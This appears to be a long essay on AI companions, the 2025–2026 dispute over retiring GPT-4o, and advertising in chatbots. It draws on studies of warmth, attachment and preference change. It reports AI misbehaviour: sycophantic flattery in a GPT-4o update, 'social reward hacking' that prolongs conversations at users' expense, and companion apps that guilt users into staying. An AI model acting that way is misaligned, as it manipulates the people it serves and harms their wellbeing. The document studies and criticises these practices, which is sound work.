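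Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting, perhaps because people found the warmest setting uncanny. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to 0.28 on this scale, and that models were getting warmer each year. Companies may therefore have been approaching the level that produces the most attachment without aiming for it.

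Memory had mostly null effects, which is less than theories about a shared past would suggest. This may be partly because warmth makes a model seem to remember. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13 points more personalised than the others did.

Emotional conversations made people rely more on the AI but left them with slightly worse emotional health than political ones did, by 0.06 standard deviations. This difference seems to reflect a missed benefit rather than harm, because people who had emotional conversations were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, while those who discussed politics were a little better off. The comparison with people who talked to the AI once is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, but it fits Kirk and colleagues' suggestion that emotional conversations took up time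 that people could have used better.

### Wanting more and liking less

A person's desire for something is weaker evidence that it is good for her if she comes to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in the averages and then looked for it in individuals. They used sadness at parting from the AI as a measure of wanting, and found that 23% of participants became sadder at parting from it while liking it less.

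That figure is less alarming than it looks, because everyone had to go into one of four groups, and random variation in people's ratings could have put about a quarter of them in this one. The comparison between models is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm model also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, there was one more for every 11.

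Sadness may also be a poor measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another. Participants were also losing paid work at £12 an hour, although that can't explain why those with warm models were sadder. Better evidence of wanting is that 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI when given the option at the end. People were twice as likely to do this after a month as after one session, though again they had not been randomly assigned to the trials.

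Falling pleasure does not always discredit a desire. Parents of newborns often enjoy each week less than before but would still be desolate without the child. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about long relationships, in which early excitement fades while a healthy attachment deepens. But in those cases other benefits replace the excitement, such as being better understood or supported. In the trial, participants also felt less understood over time, and their health did not improve. The desire developed within four weeks without these deeper benefits, which may take longer to appear.

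So the desire is weaker evidence of what is good for the person, and it has even less authority as a target for an AI, because a system that gave people more companionship whenever they wanted it would also make them want more. Knox and colleagues compare such a design to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. The desire's claim to other people's respect changes much less. Sandra's colleagues can tell her they miss her at the quiz, but they would have no right to delete the app, even if they knew the trial's results.

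### What people choose after chance has overruled them

Kirk and colleagues varied the AI but had no condition without one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, compared an AI with a person. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather tell an AI or another participant about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and participants knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Random assignment matters because people who seek out AI differ from those who don't, which is also a problem for any system trying to infer preferences from behaviour.

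In a study by Shi and colleagues, participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for an AI. The AI's replies were equally empathetic whether or not participants had asked for it, according to a language model that graded them. Yet when asked whom they would rather talk to next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference held even among participants who had asked for a human.

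Before the conversation, 67.7% of those who would talk to the AI and 62.2% of those who would talk to a person chose the AI. Talking to the AI raised that share by only two or three points, while talking to a person cut it by about 17. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after were worded a little differently. Still, most of the gap seems to come from people who had expected to prefer an AI and changed their minds after five minutes with a stranger.

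Shi and colleagues' 28-day study, which they ran with OpenAI, shows a clearer movement towards AI. They analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for talking about personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.)

The effect depended on what participants discussed. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It rose from 24.9% to 34.4% among those assigned open-ended conversations and hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics. Using ChatGPT every day made people want to confide in it only if they had already done so. But Shi and colleagues asked what people would prefer and did not track whether anyone phoned a friend less often.

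### How much of the shift is learning?

People's beliefs changed along with their preferences. After five minutes with the AI, participants found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Those who had first asked for a human now rated the AI's support as highly as those who had asked for AI had rated it before the conversation. People who talked to a human also found their partner much less judgmental than they had feared.

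A man who expects a chatbot to give him only slogans, and then finds that it helps him think about his father's death, has a good reason to use it again. He may care about the same things as before and just have a better idea of where to find them. Part of the shift that Shi and colleagues found is probably of this kind, and that part deserves as much authority as anything else people learn from experience.

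First impressions of a warm AI are unusually flattering. Its advantage in Kirk and colleagues' trial was greatest in the first session and had shrunk by more than half by the twentieth, so someone who judges it by a good first conversation is judging it when its advantage is largest. Shi and colleagues compared the AI with an untrained stranger, so their finding that it was more comforting doesn't show how it compares with a sister.

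People may also mistake agreement for understanding. In the 28-day study, the AI's validation of a person's feelings was among the strongest predictors of a later preference for AI, though this is only a correlation. Kirk and colleagues also tested Llama for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Its average score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% when they steered it from well below the coldest setting in the trials to well above the warmest. If Sandra comes back to Mateo because it understood her quarrel with her ex-husband, she should want to know whether it would have understood his side equally well.

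### People also create the desire for themselves

Suppose Sandra had become attached to Colin, the hotel's night porter. He is there at three in the morning, tells her about his own divorce, remembers the date of her daughter's exam and looks disappointed when she leaves early. After eight months she would rather spend an evening with him than go to the quiz. Colin produced that desire using most of the same means as a companion app, and he may have done it on purpose, as people often do in courtship.

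Nobody would discount a person's desire for Colin's company because Colin produced it. She can hardly want his company in particular before she has met him, and every attachment to an individual is produced by that individual. The parity view is right on this point, so an argument against companions needs more than the fact that the product creates the demand for itself. Colin could also fail the tests that some apps fail. If he sulked whenever she got ready to leave, he would be manipulating her, and her staying would be poor evidence that she enjoyed his company.

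But when Colin chooses to sit with Sandra, she usually learns that he likes her, because he gets tired and has other people he could talk to. Mateo replies at any hour to anyone who has the app, so its availability is convenient for Sandra but can't show that she is worth anybody's time.

### What a mutual partner adds

*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes several philosophical traditions on this question. For Aristotle, friends wish each other well for the other's own sake. This gives Sandra reasons to want Colin's company beyond how it makes her feel. She can cheer him up when his mother is ill, and he can risk telling her that she is being unfair to her ex-husband.

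Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, also think AI companions lack reciprocity. Trust between two people grows because both are vulnerable, but only the user of a companion can get hurt. They add that caring for others gives people a sense of purpose, and that a chatbot has no needs for the user to meet. If they are right, the apps that produce pleas for reassurance offer users an imitation of caring for someone.

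Companies also have a power over the relationship that Colin lacks. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) notes that philosophers such as John Danaher and Shannon Vallor have asked whether the AI could be a genuine partner, and points out that the relationship also involves the developer, who can change the AI overnight. Users whose companions changed in this way described them as cold, or as a different person, and users protested similarly when they lost GPT-4o.

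The reply is that people can take comfort in something that doesn't return their care, as they do with novels and the radio. *The Illusion of Friendship* finds support for this view in Epicurean and Confucian thought, which both value some unequal relationships, such as those between mentor and pupil or parent and child. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) say that a relationship with an AI matters because the user perceives one, and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant.

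There is good evidence that AI companions do comfort people. In experiments De Freitas describes, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came back each day for a week but did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met face to face.

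This reply succeeds for part of what Sandra wants. If she wants to calm down after a bad shift, it doesn't matter whether Mateo is calm too, and she is the best judge of whether it works. But if she also wants to matter to somebody, feeling calm doesn't satisfy that desire. A companion that calms her while only seeming to satisfy her desire to matter may make it harder for her to notice the difference.

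Telling her that Mateo is software wouldn't help, because she already knows. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that persists despite a person's beliefs. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work for months on a simple chatbot called ELIZA, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. A disclosure test for companions would have to reveal something users don't already know, such as that the company trained the character to prolong conversations.

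### Who gains from the attachment?

Muldoon and Parke's larger complaint is that a lonely person installs a companion to feel less lonely, but the company earns more the longer she uses the companion and the more she depends on it. They call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. The title of their article adapts Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life and stands in the way of it. In their account, companions reward intimate disclosure until users find it hard to stop, leave all the power with the developer, and draw people away from human company, which is more demanding.

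The audit of farewells supports the first part of this. There is less evidence so far that companions draw users away from other people. Shi and colleagues found a change in stated preferences, and Kirk and colleagues found no detectable effect on social health after four weeks. Muldoon and Parke grant that many users are unaffected and that a company also profits by giving people something they value. They leave out general-purpose chatbots because the finances of those products work differently. But among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey who had used AI for company or emotional support, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot and only 5% a dedicated companion. An explanation based on the companion business can't cover most of those people.

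Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe a problem that could arise even without a greedy company. Developers usually train an AI on what users want and then check its success by asking them. If the relationship changes both what a user wants and how she judges the results, the standard the AI is meant to meet changes as it tries to meet it. They call their response to this problem "socioaffective alignment", which means making an AI behave well within a relationship where each side shapes the other. The failure they fear most is "social reward hacking", which can happen without anyone intending it and in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings while harming the person's long-term well-being.

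They think such an AI faces three conflicts inside the user: between her present and future interests, between her own choices and those the AI has shaped, and between its company and other people's. For guidance, they use a psychological theory according to which everyone needs competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of belonging with others). This has one clear advantage over asking Sandra what she wants now, because she needed to belong before she installed the app, so the app can't have created that need.

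But the theory doesn't settle whether Sandra should go to the quiz. An evening with Mateo might leave her feeling steady enough to see her colleagues the next week, or it might be her fortieth in a row. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence. Designers can at least stop distorting the evidence of what she wants. If Mateo answered "goodnight" with "goodnight", and sometimes asked how the quiz had gone, her return the following evening would be a much better sign that she liked being there.

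## The dispute over retiring GPT-4o

A company that gets people attached to an AI can also take it away, as OpenAI did twice with GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. Some users wanted it back because they relied on it at work, and others mourned it as a friend. If Sandra's wish for Mateo's company is weak evidence of what is good for her, these users' wish to keep GPT-4o may also be weak evidence of what is good for them, but that doesn't settle what OpenAI owed them.

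### From release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that caused the model to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers to prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the ratings probably increased the flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

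Users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the model back for paying users. Fortune (2026) reports that he said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu,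 2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September that ChatGPT might now switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, whichever model the user had picked.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) recounts that protesters disputed the figure, pointing out that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. Even 0.1% may be a lot of people, since OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users the previous spring, and 0.1% of that is half a million.

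Two weeks after the retirement went ahead, more than thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. By October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. Developers can still build GPT-4o into their own software, but OpenAI plans to end that too on 14 January 2027.

### What the protesters wanted

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed practical dependence on it. Each figure includes the 6% that expressed both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Another had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not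 Rui".

Lai also found that people who felt coerced were more likely to talk about rights. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern.

Wu's study was much larger, covering 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, 42% asked for continued access to the model, 12% for a fairer transition, and about 1% for compensation or similar redress.

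These percentages describe people who chose to post, not GPT-4o's users in general. Users who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. A few enthusiasts can also dominate a sample, and the ten most active accounts in Lai's wrote 28% of the posts. People writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger. The results also vary with the sample. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

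Another weakness of Wu's figures is that a language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories. So far Wu has checked only how it sorted the reasons, using one human coder and 200 posts. The studies are good evidence of which reasons and demands existed, but they can't establish how many users shared them.

### Did the users know what they wanted?

One protester in Lai's sample compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches a child's plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" The comparison rests on a serious argument. These users were adults who had talked to GPT-4o for months, tried its replacement and preferred the original, so they had better evidence than anyone at OpenAI about how the two models suited them. Overruling them for their own good would therefore be paternalistic.

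But a company can withdraw a product without being paternalistic. A bus company that cuts a half-empty route isn't judging where its passengers should go. OpenAI similarly cited low use when it retired GPT-4o, and in the same announcement restated its principle of "treating adults like adults". The charge of paternalism fits the September change better, because the company then overrode users' choice of model based on what they were discussing. Concern for users' good may also have influenced the retirement. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements in GPT-5.

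People can also know they prefer one model without knowing why. Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each. An automated system scored the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini scored higher for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the danger in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

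A user who wanted GPT-4o because she thought it would notice sooner if she was in danger was probably mistaken, and might change her mind if corrected. But the study doesn't refute someone who just liked how GPT-4o talked. The researchers tested only the smallest GPT-5 model, and a ten-turn script can't reproduce a year of shared jokes. The scores may also leave out what people missed about GPT-4o.

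### The model that made its own defenders

The opposing argument is that GPT-4o's design made users want to keep it. VentureBeat describes a "loyalty loop", in which OpenAI trained the model on human feedback to give emotionally gratifying answers, which led people to use it more, and the more they used it, the readier they were to campaign for it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon went further, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoping it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but maintained that the protest was itself evidence that something was wrong with the model.

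Some evidence supports this. The April update showed how training on users' approval can push a model towards flattery, and OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before that. The trial of warm and cold models had shown that a model's manner can increase attachment without improving people's health. Several families sued OpenAI from August 2025 onwards, and seven lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

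The protest alone proves much less than Roon thought. A model that gave people excellent help would have loyal defenders too, so their loyalty can't show which kind of model GPT-4o was. That would take separate evidence, such as whether it praised bad plans as warmly as good ones. The April version did something like that, but it lasted only a few days and can't explain attachments that had grown over a year. The argument is also weaker against users who can check their claims. If the owner of a creative business says her work got worse when she lost GPT-4o, she can compare her work from before and after, and a loyalty loop doesn't make that comparison worthless.

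The wish to keep GPT-4o therefore rests partly on well-informed judgment and partly on attachment that the model would have encouraged whether or not it was helping. How much this matters depends on what the wish is supposed to oblige OpenAI to do.

### To keep the model

The most demanding duty would be to keep running GPT-4o for those who want it. This would require computing power, staff, and work to deal with the model's known faults. A preference rarely creates such a duty, even when nothing about how it formed is suspect. A publisher may fairly let a novel go out of print even if some readers rightly love it. Doubts about where the wish to keep GPT-4o came from further weaken the case for this duty.

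Many protesters later reduced their demands. In July 2026, an alliance led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, or at least to promise not to delete them. Anthropic had promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs far less than running a service, so even a doubtful wish could justify it. Publishing them is harder to justify because OpenAI could never recall the copies if critics turned out to be right about the harm.

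### To ease the loss

The duty to ease the loss of GPT-4o depends on how much people will suffer and on who contributed to that suffering, so it can exist even if their attachment is unwise. Similarly, a doctor who has prescribed an addictive painkiller for a year shouldn't stop it overnight. Even if she thinks the patient's craving is no evidence of what is good for him, the withdrawal will hurt him, and her prescriptions helped to cause it. If the company created the attachment to GPT-4o by questionable means, it owes users more help.

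In practice, this means giving people notice and a period in which they can use both models. Naito recommends a short overlap. Lai suggests archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship to another model, although these would do little for someone who thinks Rui can exist only in GPT-4o. People may also want to say goodbye. One user wrote after the August removal that they wished they'd had the chance.

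OpenAI did badly by this standard in August 2025 and better the second time. Paying users had about six months with both models, but free users had no overlap. ChatGPT users got two weeks' notice of the final retirement. Developers got three months' notice for GPT-4o, and OpenAI's current policy promises them at least six months for most models, barring safety or compliance concerns. Someone who has confided in a model every night for a year needs time too, just as a business needs time to rewrite its software.

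Old conversations now continue with a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. This is convenient for anyone halfway through a task such as a tax return, but the user who named Rui would find another model answering in Rui's place.

OpenAI's main remedy was to make its newer models warmer and let users adjust the warmth. This gives people some of what they miss, but it could create the same attachment and lead to the same problem when those models are retired.

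### To consult users

Of the duties a company might have to its users, the duty to consult them depends least on the merits of what they want. A council that plans to close a library should hear from the people who use it, even if the council is entitled to close it and some of them go there only to keep warm. They will bear the consequences, and they know things about the library that the council doesn't. Wu argues similarly that companies know how their AI models work, but users know what they do with them and what a change will disrupt.

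OpenAI lacked this kind of knowledge in August 2025. Altman told Platformer that the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with a better model and hadn't considered the one-sided bonds some users had formed. Consulting users for a few weeks might have revealed those bonds. It would also have answered the most common demand in Wu's sample, since a company that consults people has to tell them its reasons.

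The April update shows how consultation can go wrong. OpenAI consulted users in the sense that it counted their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and watched how they reacted in a trial, but it drew the wrong conclusions from the results. A rating records whether someone liked a reply, but not why. A better consultation would ask people for their reasons and let the company respond that a model was missing signs of danger. It would also include people who weren't posting under the hashtag, such as users who were glad to leave GPT-4o and families who say it harmed someone.

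### Can a company cite its own influence?

Roon came close to saying that the protesters wanted GPT-4o only because OpenAI had trained it to please them. OpenAI didn't give this as its reason for retiring the model, and the argument would be strange coming from the company because it did the training itself.

Still, if GPT-4o flattered people whatever they proposed, their wish to keep it is weaker evidence of what is good for them, whether OpenAI or an independent psychologist points this out. If such wishes were given full weight, the most manipulative products would be the hardest to withdraw. For example, a company whose chatbot had made users feel too guilty to leave would have to keep it running for their sake.

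OpenAI could cite the origin of users' attachment to GPT-4o as a reason not to keep the model, but not as a reason to withdraw it without warning or to ignore the people who objected. Similarly, a landlord who has let a roof rot may have good reason to close the flat because it is no longer fit to live in, but he can't dismiss the tenants' need for a new home, because his neglect caused it.

There are also reasons to have someone else check the company's diagnosis. Retiring a model saves money, so OpenAI has an interest in believing that the wish to keep it is unhealthy. OpenAI had also earned money from that wish. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* notes that after August 2025, users needed a $20 monthly subscription to get GPT-4o back. A company that treats a preference as a good reason to charge people shouldn't dismiss it as worthless once it becomes expensive to satisfy.

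What a company owes its users also depends on whether it could have foreseen their attachment. In August 2025 OpenAI could say the attachment surprised it, but by February 2026 it no longer could. The company behind Replika, a companion app, could hardly ever have said so, because attachment was what the app offered. In a Harvard Business School study that Keeman and Keeman describe, about 37% of Replika users called their Replika a partner. When the company removed erotic roleplay from the app in 2023, users felt betrayed and reacted as if their companion had died, according to research by Ciriello and colleagues that Lai cites.

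It would be hard to argue that Replika had to provide erotic roleplay forever, and Naito classes the change as one of safety and content rules. But Replika had a stronger duty than OpenAI to ease the loss, and a slightly different one. When GPT-4o disappeared, everyone knew that OpenAI had removed it. Replika users still had their companions, but the companions no longer responded as they had the day before, which from a partner would look like rejection. A company in that position should at least tell users beforehand that it is changing the rules, so that they don't blame themselves.

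## Advertising in chatbots and the influencer's commercial interest

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in the United States. Advertisers could now pay to influence what a chatbot's users saw, and perhaps what they came to want.

Graham, an imaginary school caretaker, asks a chatbot how he could get fitter at home. It suggests a rowing machine, which he had never considered, and by spring he is rowing every morning and looking forward to it. Then he hears that the manufacturer pays the chatbot's owner a commission on sales, and he wonders whether he should think less of his new enthusiasm. Economists and philosophers argued about similar cases long before chatbots, mostly involving products such as breakfast cereal, hair dye and after-shave.

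### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the belief that a rich country should keep producing more because its people keep wanting more. He argued that wants can't justify production if the production creates them. In his example, demons give a man a passion for silk shirts one morning and for chamber pots the next. If the demons come uninvited, we should applaud the effort to find him shirts. But if he breeds the demons himself, and each new shirt excites them further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thought that producers create wants actively, through advertising, and passively, because people come to want what their neighbours buy. He also argued that a want can't be very urgent if it takes an expensive campaign to arouse, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

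Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants by seeing what others enjoy, and thought that the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If wants were unimportant because production had created them, literature would be worthless.

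Hayek's example of novels refutes Galbraith's claim that urgent wants must be "original with" the person who has them, but it is less effective against his argument about the demons. Galbraith accepted that a want with a bizarre or even immoral origin could still deserve satisfaction. He objected only when the process that satisfied the want had also created it. That objection is sound when satisfying the want does nothing except end the craving. A man who secretly sells itching powder and then sells the ointment has done his customers no good. But a novelist who turns someone into a reader gives her much more than relief from wanting to read. Graham's case resembles the novelist's if rowing gives him pleasure or health, and the ointment seller's if it only relieves an urge that the chatbot keeps renewing.

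Hayek also conceded in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers wanted. He thought no producer could, because rivals were trying to influence the same consumers, who also learned from one another and could choose among all the offers. His concession matters more now, because someone who asks a chatbot for a single recommendation may see no rival offer and hear from no neighbour. Graham could have asked a friend or looked in a shop, so the chatbot did not determine what he wanted, but he got less help from competition than Hayek's consumer did.

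### The customer who comes back

Robert Arrington's *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982) defends advertisers with Frankfurt's idea of reflective endorsement. Arrington imagines that a television commercial for hair dye makes him want to look young again. He argues that this desire is his own if he approves of having it. He disowns a few of the desires that advertising has given him, such as one for a steak sauce whose name he remembered from constant repetition. But he accepts most of them, citing as evidence that he often buys the same products again "without regret or remorse".

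Arrington also denied that advertisers usually control their customers. In his account, controlling someone means intending them to do something, causing them to do it, and aiming to ensure that every necessary condition is met. Advertisers rely on wants that customers already have, such as a wish for youth or adventure, so they do not try to supply all the conditions.

Roger Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, replied that Arrington's definition is too narrow. Under that definition, an evil genius would not be controlling a man if he put electrodes in the man's brain that made him dance a jig by exploiting his existing desire for power. Crisp proposed that controlling people means causing them to act for reasons they could not accept as good ones. He did not object to a notice about a clothes sale, but he did object to advertisements that work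 through repetition, subliminal messages or a link between the product and an unconscious desire, for instance by suggesting that hair dye brings power and admirers.

Crisp argues mainly that many people have a second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. A desire produced by an advertisement that manipulates them in this way conflicts with that second-order desire, even if they are otherwise happy with the new desire. He also thinks repeat purchases prove little, because they might show only that the advertising worked extremely well.

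Crisp and Arrington both used the story of a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more ice cream by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice. James Vicary, the man behind the experiment, later called it "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*. This weakens Crisp's argument more than Arrington's, because the cinema was Crisp's clearest example of advertising that removed the possibility of choice. He can still plausibly make the weaker claim that people sometimes buy things because of associations they haven't noticed and wouldn't accept as reasons.

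In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Timothy Aylsworth objects that Crisp's argument condemns too much. Suppose a smoker asks a hypnotist to help her quit and doesn't care how. If he succeeds by working on her unconscious fears, he has manipulated her desires, but it would be odd to say he had violated her autonomy. Aylsworth therefore uses Christman's historical test, which asks whether the person would accept the process that produced the desire. He thinks most manipulative advertising still fails this test, since people seldom agree to let others plant desires in them for profit. On this view, the profit matters because of what the person would think of it, and Graham may not mind the commission.

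### What ChatGPT's advertisers can buy

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a trial of ads for logged-in adults on the free version or the low-cost Go subscription. OpenAI later updated the announcement to say that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be next. The company says that ads help pay for free and low-cost access, and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

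ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, labeled as sponsored. According to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails*, OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads.

Other companies made different choices that month. Anthropic kept conversations with Claude free of ads and promoted the decision in Super Bowl commercials, as AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, dropped the ads it had tested in 2024 and 2025, according to ChatGPT Ads Info's *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers*. A company without ads still has a commercial interest in its users, since it may want them to subscribe or stay longer, as the makers of companion apps do.

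Under OpenAI's rules, Graham would get an answer that nobody had paid for, perhaps with an ad for a rowing machine underneath. He could trust the answer and discount the ad. But the ad depends on the conversation, and even an independent answer can help sell the product. If ChatGPT tells him that regular exercise would do him good, and the ad below offers a way to start, the credibility of the advice makes the ad more persuasive.

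Graham also can't check the promise of independence for himself. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* doubts that the promise will last, because OpenAI now "has something different to optimize for". It notes that the coloured background behind Google's ads faded to white over the years, while the label shrank to small bold text. This is a reasonable worry about incentives, but it isn't evidence that anyone has altered an answer. Outside researchers could look for that evidence by asking the same questions many times through accounts with and without ads. A single comparison by Graham would tell him little, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question anyway.

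### Whether people notice

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared ads written by language models with ads written by human experts. The first study, with 400 people, used ads tailored to readers who scored high on openness or neuroticism. People preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. The second study, with 800 people, used ads that appealed to authority, consensus, reasoning or scarcity, and people preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. The AI's ads did best when they appealed to authority (63.0%) or consensus (62.5%).

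Meguellati and colleagues found that people were 21.2 percentage points less likely to prefer an AI-made ad when they correctly recognised it as AI-made, but that people still preferred the AI's ads overall. The study measured which of two ads people preferred, not whether they wanted the product. Knowing that a machine wrote an ad is also different from knowing that someone paid for it, and Graham's argument depends on the latter.

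In an experiment closer to Graham's case, summarised by Meguellati and colleagues, Tang and colleagues placed personalised ads inside a chatbot's replies. People often failed to notice the ads when they weren't disclosed. Disclosure made people trust the chatbot less and find the ads more intrusive. OpenAI has promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment doesn't describe what ChatGPT's users see, but it suggests that many of them wouldn't notice if a company broke such a promise.

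In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, the legal scholar Mauricio Figueroa (2026) argues that the law should forbid undisclosed promotion in conversations with companion chatbots, including those that users pay for. People talking to a companion reasonably believe that they are in a relationship and not a market. If a chatbot companion named Mateo told its user Sandra how good she would look in a certain coat, she might take a sales pitch for a compliment. Figueroa grants that the economic harm from one such remark would look trivial, but thinks the damage comes from the scale of the practice and its effect on conversation as a medium.

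### What a paid recommendation is worth

One reason to discount a preference because its source profits is that the source's advice may be poor evidence. An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before Graham hears any advice, there is a 0.4 probability that a rowing machine would suit him. An honest adviser, who sometimes makes mistakes, recommends 80% of the items that suit a person and 20% of those that don't. If this adviser recommends the machine, the probability that it suits him becomes

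P(suits | recommended) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

A paid adviser recommends 60% of the suitable items and 60% of the unsuitable ones, because the commission is the same for both. Graham's probability that a recommended item is suitable is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.36) = 0.4, the same as before the recommendation.

The same sums are easier to follow with 100 possible purchases, of which 40 would suit him. The last row is for a user who thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or paid.

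| Adviser | Suitable items recommended (of 40) | Unsuitable items recommended (of 60) | Chance that a recommended item suits him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 32 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Paid | 24 | 36 | 0.40 |
| Could be either | 28 | 24 | 0.54 |

The paid adviser's recommendation is not evidence for or against the machine. When Graham finds out about the commission, he should return to his earlier probability of 0.4 and look for better information. He should go lower only if the adviser favoured unsuitable products, perhaps because manufacturers pay the highest commissions on products that are hard to sell. If the adviser recommended 40% of suitable products and 70% of unsuitable ones, the probability would fall to about 0.28.

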